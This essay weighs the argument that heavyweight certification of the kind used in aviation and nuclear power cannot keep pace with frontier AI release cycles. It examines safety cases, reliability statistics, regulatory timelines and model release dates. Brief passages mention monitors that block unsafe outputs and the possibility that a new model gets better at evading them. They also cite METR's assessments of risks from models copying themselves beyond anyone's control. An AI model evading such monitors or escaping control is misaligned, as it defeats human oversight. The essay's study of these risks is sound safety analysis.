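# Certification timescales, frontier AI release cycles and the case against heavyweight safety assurance

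## What is the argument against heavyweight assurance, and who makes it?

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, a company has to persuade an independent authority that a system is acceptably safe before putting it into service. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work under looser rules. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 both rely on documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk, and neither law makes developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. Some safety engineers think developers should adopt the older industries' approach anyway. One reply is that this approach takes years while new models come out every few months, so a careful company that adopted it alone would only let less careful rivals get ahead.

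Judging that reply takes some vocabulary first, because AI developers and safety engineers often use the same words for different things.

### Terms from safety engineering

Assurance means both the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe and the evidence this work produces. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. A company may do a great deal of assurance that nobody certifies, and a certificate is only as reliable as the assurance it is based on.

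A functional safety standard sets out how engineers should make sure that the parts of a system meant to prevent harm do so. The usual example is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment and is the basis for standards for railways, chemical plants and cars. For a factory press with a light beam that stops the machine when a hand gets in the way, engineers following IEC 61508 work out what harm the press could do, decide how reliable the stopping function has to be, and give it one of four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 corresponds to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour, and level 4 to between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$, or at worst one in about 11,000 years of running. The level determines how strictly the engineers must specify, build and test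 the function, and how independent its assessors must be.

Civil aviation has its own standard for software, DO-178. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports no known commercial crash caused by a failure of software certified under this standard. That count leaves out software that did what a bad specification asked, which is roughly what happened on the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019. The accompanying target for flight control, no more than $10^{-9}$ failures an hour, applies to the aircraft function as a whole; DO-178 grades the rigour of the software work and sets no failure rate. Even with these qualifications, records like this make safety engineers impatient with AI companies. Heavyweight assurance is a convenient name for the practices these industries share: hazard analysis, controlled development, independent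 review, and approval before use.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer carries the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary AI model as an illustration, without claiming that it would suffice for a real one. The objective was to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument was that the model lacked the ability to do such harm, and the evidence included test results and reports from outsiders who had tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The scope covered who could use the model and how, and allowed for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts around it. Once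 the developer had used up that allowance, it would need a new safety case.

A high-assurance safety case shows that the chance of catastrophe is very low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, suggested in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) that this might mean a total existential risk below 0.25% over the whole life of an AI company.

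Frontier developers mostly publish frontier safety frameworks rather than safety cases. A framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk across all its most capable models. In it, the company typically promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model turns out to be capable of X. A safety case covers one system and, as Buhl and colleagues explain, must show that following the framework keeps that system's risk acceptable, which includes defending the choice of X.

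### The critique that provokes the reply

Critics from safety engineering say that the frameworks, and the safety cases that some of them mention, use their field's terms without following its practices. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers argue for a model's safety after building it, whereas an engineer would begin the safety case at the design stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, want to bring the two fields together, but they also find that emerging frontier practice often departs from established risk management and may undermine it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), which proposes stronger frameworks, concedes that current AI safety cases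 are best guesses compared with those in nuclear power or aviation.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. Still, it is hard to blame the whole gap on immature science. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although neither measure needs a research breakthrough or obviously takes years.

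### The reply in five premises

The reply to the critics concerns the rest of the package, the slow and expensive part. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Heavyweight certification takes years.
2. Developers replace or substantially change frontier models within months.
3. A developer that adopted heavyweight certification would therefore fall behind its rivals.
4. The lead would pass to less careful developers.
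5. With less careful developers in the lead, the total risk from AI would be higher than if the careful one had kept pace.

So no developer should adopt heavyweight assurance alone.

This argument is reconstructed from premises that different people put forward. Most of them were writing about subjects related to certification, not certification itself, and some would reject the conclusion.

The statements closest to premise 1 concern other kinds of delay. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years and the IEC every three to twelve, which they consider too slow for frontier AI. Those intervals show how often committees revisit a standard, not how long one product spends under review. Greenblatt comes closer, since he thinks a company that stopped work until it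 could make a high-assurance safety case would have to stop for many years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the safeguards the old version implied for much more capable models, such as security against state-backed thieves, could have required a pause of years.

Greenblatt and Karnofsky expect the delay because developers do not yet know how to produce the evidence or build the protection in the time available, not because they expect a regulatory backlog. More staff and better procedures can shorten a backlog, but missing science would delay even a fast and willing regulator. Citing them in support of "certification takes years" therefore slightly changes the subject, from how slow the process is to whether anyone could pass it.

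Premise 2 has more direct support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining, new data and access to new tools. A business that builds on another company's model may not control when the model changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) raises the same problem for a company's own auditors and notes that auditing more often pulls engineers and safety staff away from their main work.

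But these are all arguments for better assurance. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to have deep access to the companies. To deal with change, they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail. One can accept premise 2 in full and still want far more scrutiny than exists now.

Premise 3 comes from the companies and their sympathisers. Greenblatt calls a pause of many years "lethal" to a company's competitiveness. Similarly, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that with AI advancing so fast, unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises Anthropic's case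 as a combination of premises 3 and 4: the company would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, and less responsible actors could take the lead.

The fullest official statement of premises 4 and 5 is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote that February. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others moved ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Greenblatt adds that a pause would prevent a relatively responsible company from using its own powerful systems, even without high assurance of their safety, to reduce the risk that other AI projects create.

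The worry is older than the 2026 policy. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested an escape clause for this situation. Karnofsky's earlier report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* warns that incomplete enforcement of safety commitments could put responsible actors at a disadvantage in a global race. Readers quoted the report in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

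### Two arguments that can fail separately

Premises 1 to 3 form a timescale argument, that certification is too slow for models that developers replace every few months. Premises 4 and 5 form a displacement argument, that if a careful developer slows down alone, it shifts development to less careful ones and so raises total risk. People tend to state the two together, but the arguments rest on different kinds of fact, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

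The timescale argument would be wrong if, for example, an authority could approve a developer's methods once and then check only what changes, so that certification took weeks per release. The displacement argument would then no longer apply to certification, because a company could adopt certification without falling far behind. The displacement argument would still hold as a general warning about any measure that slows one company down. Karnofsky's own leading example, securing model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), involves no certifier.

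Even if the timescale argument is right and a developer that sought certification would lose its lead, total risk would not necessarily rise. The next company might be just as careful, or the slowdown might persuade rivals or governments to follow, though Karnofsky doubts this would happen under present conditions. In either case, the developer would have a commercial reason to refuse heavyweight assurance but not a safety reason.

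Even if premise 4 is true, premise 5 does not follow from it alone. Total risk can be treated roughly as the careful developer's contribution plus everyone else's. If the careful developer adopts heavyweight assurance alone, its own contribution falls by some amount $a$, because it builds more slowly and more safely. The others' contribution rises by some amount $b$, because they gain customers, talent and influence, and because the careful developer can do less to restrain them. Premise 5 is true only if $b > a$. Evidence that less careful companies would move ahead shows, at most, that $b$ is above zero. Anthropic writes that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe, which is a weaker claim than the argument requires.

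The displacement argument works only for a developer that is more careful than whoever would replace it, but any developer can use it. Anthropic sells frontier models and has an obvious interest in concluding that it should keep building them. Greenblatt works outside the companies and reaches much the same conclusion, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. But he also expects the leaders of companies he considers less responsible to reason along similar lines, if they consider a pause at all.

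### What the argument leaves standing

None of the five premises implies that assurance is worthless. Greenblatt thinks it could be reasonable for a company to use safety cases to direct its own safety work, and he expects responsible companies to accept small delays and spend a small or moderate share of their resources on safety. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", which is a reason to choose measures that burden the business less, but not an excuse for lacking an internal auditor. The premises don't rule out stopping altogether either. Greenblatt thinks some companies would pause if their leaders put the danger above 50%. Karnofsky can imagine a future in which the best option left is for one company to pause alone to raise the alarm, though he opposes promising in advance to do so.

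The conclusion also applies only to a developer acting alone, and the people who supply the premises intend that limit. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Greenblatt makes an explicit exception for a pause imposed on all major developers. Karnofsky allows that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, and he agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. He does not expect Anthropic to have that certainty soon, since he sees no broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

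## Why does certification take years in aviation, rail and nuclear power?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years. It says an amended type, meaning a major change to a design it has already approved, typically takes three to five. The Boeing 737 MAX, an amended type, took just over five years, from Boeing's application in January 2012 to FAA certification in March 2017. In Europe, a large aircraft usually needs five to seven years, according to *From idea to the sky* by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

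These figures cover the whole period from application to certificate, including a great deal that regulators don't cause. It helps to know who does what during those years before applying the figures to AI.

### What the clock measures

A manufacturer goes to EASA once it has a well-defined concept. They first agree which rules apply to the design, including special conditions for anything the existing rules do not cover, and then how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule. Demonstrating compliance is the longest phase. EASA allows five years for large aircraft and can extend this for good reason. If the process takes longer than five years, EASA may also update the rules for that aircraft to reflect what it has learned in the meantime.

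The manufacturer does most of this work. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the American process into seven phases and lists the duties of the applicant and the agency. In the test phase, the applicant supplies engineering data, flies the aircraft and corrects any faults found, while the FAA checks the findings and inspects the prototypes. A company that wanted to sell airliners would have to finish the design and build and fly prototypes even if the FAA did not exist. The five to nine years therefore include this development work as well as the extra work that certification adds.

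That extra work can be large even for a new version of an existing aircraft. When Airbus put a new fuel tank in the rear fuselage of the A321neo to make the longer-range A321XLR, EASA had to write special conditions on crash safety, fire and occupant protection. EASA says the certification involved more than 400 joint meetings of technical experts, 900 hours of test flights on three aircraft and over 500 certification documents.

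In nuclear power the applicant's work is easier to separate from the regulator's, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) times its review from the day it accepts an application. On the last day of 2016, NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for NRC approval of its first design. The company had already worked on the design for eight years, and more than 800 of its staff had contributed to the application, which ran to nearly 12,000 pages. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* puts the review at just under 42 months, during which the NRC could also audit more than two million pages of supporting documents. The review therefore took less than a third of the time between the start of NuScale's work and the approval. The approval still did not allow anyone to build a plant.

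TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, moved faster. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC (2026) authorised the permit in March 2026, after a technical review of less than 18 months. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, TerraPower had done years of preparatory work with the regulator before applying. It will also need a separate operating licence before it can run the plant.

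European law limits how long the authority may take to authorise a rail vehicle. Under the European Union (2018) regulation, the authority has one month to check that an application is complete and four more to decide. If the vehicle matches an already approved type, the authority has one month in total. It can pause the time limit when it has a justified doubt and the applicant agrees to an extension.

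Operators report that the process takes far longer than five months. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026), a position paper from the European railway companies' association, cites a survey in which authorising a train after an upgrade to Europe's common signalling system took between one and four years. The EU's rail agency consistently accounts for about five months of that, or roughly a tenth to two-fifths of the total. CER is lobbying for simpler rules and has an incentive to pick a painful example, but its grievance against the agency makes it unlikely to understate the agency's share.

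Much of the remaining time goes on preparing documents for the outside bodies that must assess the vehicle before the agency decides. CER complains that these assessors are overloaded and sometimes turn work away, so some of the delay is queuing. Some is also clerical. When French operators changed the radios on 132 types of vehicle, they sorted the types into twelve groups and needed only twelve technical assessments, but they still had to file 132 applications because the agency's online system could not handle a combined one.

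So a long certification can include ordinary design work, gathering safety evidence, the authority's review, fixing the problems that tests and reviewers find, and waiting. An AI developer has no reason to copy the waiting and doesn't need to build an airframe, but it would find gathering safety evidence the hardest part to avoid.

### How engineers build the evidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, break traditional safety engineering into eight steps, which for an aircraft autopilot look like this:

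1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world in which the autopilot will work: the aircraft's aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail, the pilots.
2. **System requirements.** They state what the autopilot must achieve in that world, such as holding altitude within a certain range, without yet saying how.
3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
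4. **Safety requirements.** They set limits on what the system may do and how often it may fail. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may lead to catastrophe.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard.
6. **System specification.** They describe how the autopilot will work.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build it and show that the result meets the safety requirements.
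8. **Assurance case.** They argue that all this work justifies confidence in the system, so that an authority can decide whether to let it into service.

Engineers repeat these steps until no new hazards appear. If they worry about fire in the electronics bay and add a fire suppression system, they must then ask what happens when that system fails, which may lead to new requirements and another round of checks. A lot of rework therefore happens long before a regulator has anything to review.

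Bloomfield and Rushby think industry has mastered verification, which consists mainly of code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. This work is slow and expensive but well understood. They trace modern aircraft accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, to requirements validation and the steps it relies on. Those steps depend on skilled people imagining what could go wrong. Software can automate some of the checks, but doubling the number of computers would not halve the time required.

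For AI, the difficulty extends to all the technical steps. Engineers do not understand in detail how a trained model produces its outputs, so they struggle to specify and verify it, which is where aviation is strongest. A general-purpose model also has no single environment. Its developer does not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to help run a chemical plant, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the builders of each application would have to do most of the first five steps themselves. That leaves the developer mostly with testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think such testing gives very low confidence, and they suggest surrounding the model with simpler components, such as a monitor that blocks unsafe outputs and that engineers can verify thoroughly.

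The certification times in aviation and nuclear power come from industries that know how to carry out each step, so they may be a poor guide to how long the same steps would take for a frontier model. Certifying a model could be faster because there is no hardware to flight-test, or slower because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

### Why years of testing cannot replace the rest

Running a system for a long time to see whether it fails is a simpler alternative to most of the eight steps. It works when the reliability target is modest, but it is badly inadequate for the targets in the most critical roles.

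Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of getting through $t$ hours without one is $e^{-rt}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at rate $r$ would pass it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-rt} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

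The multiplier rises from 3 at 95% confidence to 4.6 at 99%. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives both multipliers for the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard. The table below uses 95% confidence and adds the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. These figures all assume that no failures occur during the test.

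| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 10,000 units at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ (level 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| $10^{-6}$ (level 2) | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-7}$ (level 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| $10^{-8}$ (level 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ (aviation target) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

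The 900 hours that Airbus flew with the A321XLR are tiny compared with these numbers. Taken alone, 900 hours without a dangerous failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 300 hours, which nobody would accept for an airliner. Airbus used the test flights to check particular predictions about how the aircraft behaves, not to measure its accident rate.

Running many copies at once reduces the calendar time a test takes, as the last column shows. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered this at NASA for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure was still 114 years, and they thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten. But the expected test shrinks to 16 days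 if a system receives an input only once a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second.

An AI developer can run a model on huge numbers of recorded or invented tasks, much faster than real users would supply them, and copies of a model cost much less than aircraft. A million copies would reach three billion hours in about four months. However, this arithmetic holds only under conditions that a general-purpose model is unlikely to meet.

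One condition is that the inputs in the test must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use. Ladkin insists that this be met exactly and shows how easily an unnoticed difference can spoil the result. In one assessment, a developer assured the assessors that it had deliberately kept its software from depending on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Users of a frontier model keep finding new uses for it, and some search for inputs that make it misbehave.

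Ladkin's other main condition is perfect detection, which means somebody must notice and record every failure. A crash is easy to spot, but the developer may never record a subtly wrong answer, or advice that helps someone do harm months later. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saw the same shift in conventional software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then moved to whether the test set-up was realistic and could reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones.

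For the worst outcomes, running extra copies of a model does not shorten the time needed to demonstrate safety. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, for instance, required the chance of a mass-casualty event to be below one in ten million per year. By the same rule, demonstrating that from experience would take 30 million years without such an event. A developer cannot divide those years among copies of the model, because the target covers everything that all the copies do. Buhl and colleagues therefore had to argue from what the model was unable to do.

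### What design and process can prove

If testing cannot give enough confidence that a system meets its target, the rest has to come from knowing how engineers designed and built it. In 1993 the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much confidence that knowledge can justify, and their conclusion is a problem for both aviation and AI.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe an observer who has no prior opinion about a program. After watching it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To give it an even chance of running another billion, the observer would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failure. Someone who wants to justify an even chance of a million hours after testing for only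 1,000 must have believed in roughly that level of reliability before testing, and must have good grounds for that belief.

A company's record with a development method could provide such grounds, but only weakly. If a method has produced $n$ successful products out of $n$, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one will succeed is:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After 20 straight successes this comes to 21/22, so there is about a 5% chance that the next product will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Formal proof is also limited, because it covers a mathematical description of the system, which may leave out something that matters in the real world.

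Heavyweight assurance therefore does not demonstrate in advance that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini later sarcastically summarized the aviation software standard as setting a very low failure probability, acknowledging that nobody could prove it, and certifying software by some other, insufficient method. Other engineers argued that because the failure probability is impossible to demonstrate, certifying software without demonstrating it is reasonable.

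Frontier AI developers cannot reject aviation's approach on the grounds that they could never prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since aircraft makers cannot prove it before an aircraft enters service either. But aircraft makers, unlike frontier developers, can explain how their software works, change designs in small steps from versions they trust, and draw on decades of accident records showing that the practice has turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini deliberately set no universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, so a developer could raise it by designing models that are easier to examine.

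### Why the evidence belongs to one version

Almost all of this evidence concerns one version of one system. When engineers fix a fault found in testing, the hours of successful running before the fix may not be good evidence about the new version, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the new version for a long time without failure.

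Repeated testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because engineers remove the faults that show up often first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was about 22 times the average time the program was then expected to run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times the average expected at that point. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

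Regulators follow a similar logic. When NuScale planned to raise the output of each reactor module from 50 to 60 megawatts, the NRC said the new version would need additional review. The European Union requires less for a modified rail vehicle. The authority may assess only the parts that changed and their effects on the unchanged parts, and it may not repeat checks from the previous authorisation. This works because an engineer can identify what changed, such as the brakes, and explain which other parts it affects.

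Retraining a model makes this hard. A software engineer who fixes a fault changes a few known lines. Training adjusts numerical weights that may be spread throughout the model, and nobody can yet tell from those adjustments which behaviours have changed. A developer might retrain a model to improve its coding and find that it has also become more willing to help with something dangerous. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, failure-free hours from the old version would then be little evidence about the new one. They would count mainly as part of the developer's track record, which, for the reasons above, is weak evidence.

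If the new model has the same uses as the old one, the description of the environment and much of the hazard analysis still apply. So does the evidence for a separate monitor that blocks unsafe outputs, provided the new model is no better at getting past it. The developer has to gather direct evidence about the model's own behaviour again. If the new model has new capabilities, the developer also has to return to the hazard analysis. A model that can now find flaws in software, for example, poses hazards that the developer had no reason to consider before.

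Even the million copies from the earlier example would help much less if the developer collects the three billion hours from real use. The evidence needed to vouch for the model would arrive about four months after release, and a developer that replaces its models every few months would be close to retiring it by then.

### How far regulators can shorten the process

Recent changes at the NRC show how much a determined government can cut review times. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It required the NRC to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. To enforce the deadlines, it capped the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants. The NRC aligned its review schedules with 12- and 18-month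 limits from the day of the order.

The agency then began rewriting its rules. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 removes that requirement and lets companies complete licensing in stages. In October the NRC changed its hearings, in which members of the public and others can contest an application. These hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). They will now begin during the technical review, and the NRC aims to finish most within about a year. Another new rule lets applicants directly use earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors.

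These measures mainly cut waiting and duplication. The hearing rule, for instance, does not change the safety standards, though some experts quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) worry about the agency's independence and transparency. An NRC official quoted in the same article said that rulemaking that normally takes five to seven years would take about two. The slow revision cycles of standards committees, which critics cite as a reason why standards cannot keep up with AI, may also be due more to habit and staffing than to the difficulty of the subject.

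TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* says the NRC planned for a 27-month review and finished in 18, which suggests how much time can be saved on a single review. The reforms' share of that one-third cut is unclear, because the review was already a year old when Trump signed the order, and the company also credits its complete application and quick answers to questions. Comparing TerraPower's 18 months with NuScale's 42 would exaggerate the progress, because a construction permit and a design certification are different decisions.

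The NRC's reforms have done much less to shorten the applicant's own work. NuScale's eight years of preparation and TerraPower's years of early work both fell outside the official review period, and a deadline for the regulator does not help a company's engineers find hazards faster. Better tools might help a little. Bloomfield and Rushby, who worked on a US military research programme to automate parts of certification, report that more automation is feasible, although some of the tools are still immature.

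Premise 1 is therefore right that certification takes years, but misleading about why. Once the applicant has done its part, an authority can review a novel reactor in about a year and a half and a modified train in five months. The remaining years go into designing and building the system and collecting evidence that it is safe. A frontier AI developer could avoid much of the building, but nobody knows how long it would need to collect the evidence, because no one has yet done so for a frontier model to the standard expected in aviation or nuclear power.

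## How much time do frontier releases leave for safety work, and how much would a strong safety case need?

From August 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic released a new flagship model every eight weeks on average. A five-year certification does not fit into that interval, but the comparison overstates the conflict because many of those models were modest updates and a developer can start safety work long before release day. The comparison also leaves out a different difficulty, which is that for the most serious risks, nobody yet knows what a developer should do with the extra time.

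### The release calendar

The table below covers models that each company presented as among its best at launch. The Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. Google's come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notices to developers. For OpenAI, the date of GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the other dates are those of METR's evaluation reports, as listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR published its reports on GPT-4.5 and o3 on the day those models came out, and the table relies on the assumption that it did the same for the rest.

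| Developer | Model | Date | Days since previous entry | Type, where clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | | |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | new generation |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 104 | update |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 Jun 2026 | 219 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 69 | new generation |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | | update |
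| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | update |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | new model |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | | |
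| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 Nov 2026 | 175 | new generation |

Anthropic's seven gaps have an average and a median of 56 days. OpenAI's average 111 days, but METR does not evaluate everything OpenAI releases (the version numbers jump from 5.1 to 5.6), so the real gaps are shorter. Google's real gaps are also shorter, because it had 3.6 and 3.8 versions of Gemini as well as the two in the table.

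One flagship a quarter is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of a developer's pace. At that rate, a developer would make 20 to 36 releases in the five to nine years the FAA gives for certifying a new aircraft type. At Anthropic's recent pace, it would make 33 to 59.

Developers also withdraw models quickly. Google launched three Gemini 4 models in just over a week in November 2026. According to Releasebot, Google will redirect all requests for an earlier Gemini 4 model, Argon, to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, when Carbon will be five weeks old. Any certificate that covered only Argon would lose its practical value that day.

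### Why counting releases overstates the conflict

Nine years is long enough for 36 quarterly releases, but a developer does not have to finish its safety work on one model before starting on the next. A company that spent a year assuring each model could still release one every eight weeks if it could work on six or seven at once. Its customers would get each model a year late. The company's competitive position would depend on the delay added to each model and how much rival models improved in the meantime.

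A year is a long delay by that measure. OpenAI took almost 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so a rival that held back its models for a year would be selling something close to the previous generation. A delay of a few weeks matters much less. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it, because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* explains. It restored access on 1 July, after 19 days, then launched Opus 5 later that month and Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic could sell its older models throughout, and one episode cannot show what a six-month delay would do, but it does make it harder to treat every lost week as fatal.

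The count also treats all releases alike. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and other data, which is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Later stages shape how the model behaves and improve particular skills. An update may keep the pretrained model and redo only some of the later stages, in which case more of the old safety evidence might still apply.

For example, METR could build on its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. In August 2025, it had concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious danger from models automating AI research, or from models copying themselves and operating beyond anyone's control. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on both counts. It had found no risk-critical changes in the model's design,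 in the incentives OpenAI used in training, or in what the model could access. It had also measured the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend.

New generations of models come out less often than individual releases. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as two configurations of a new large language model, and Axios quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". If a generation lasts about 13 months, as it did between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, aviation's five to nine years would span roughly five to eight generations. That is far fewer than 36 releases, but still too many to adopt aviation's timetable unchanged. Even the NRC's 18-month review of TerraPower's reactor would take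 longer than a generation.

A version number is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol share a leading number, but METR's lowest estimate of Sol's time horizon was about four times as long as Codex-Max's seven months earlier. The comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in between. Fable 5.1 is numbered like a small revision, but Anthropic reports that it and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models the company had released. Several updates that each look minor can add up to a large change, so somebody has to check the cumulative change as well as the latest update.

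### How long testers get before release

Safety testers rarely have the whole gap between releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed them. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but only days for newer models, sometimes less than a week. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story was based on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. Six months would span more than three of the recent gaps between Anthropic's releases.

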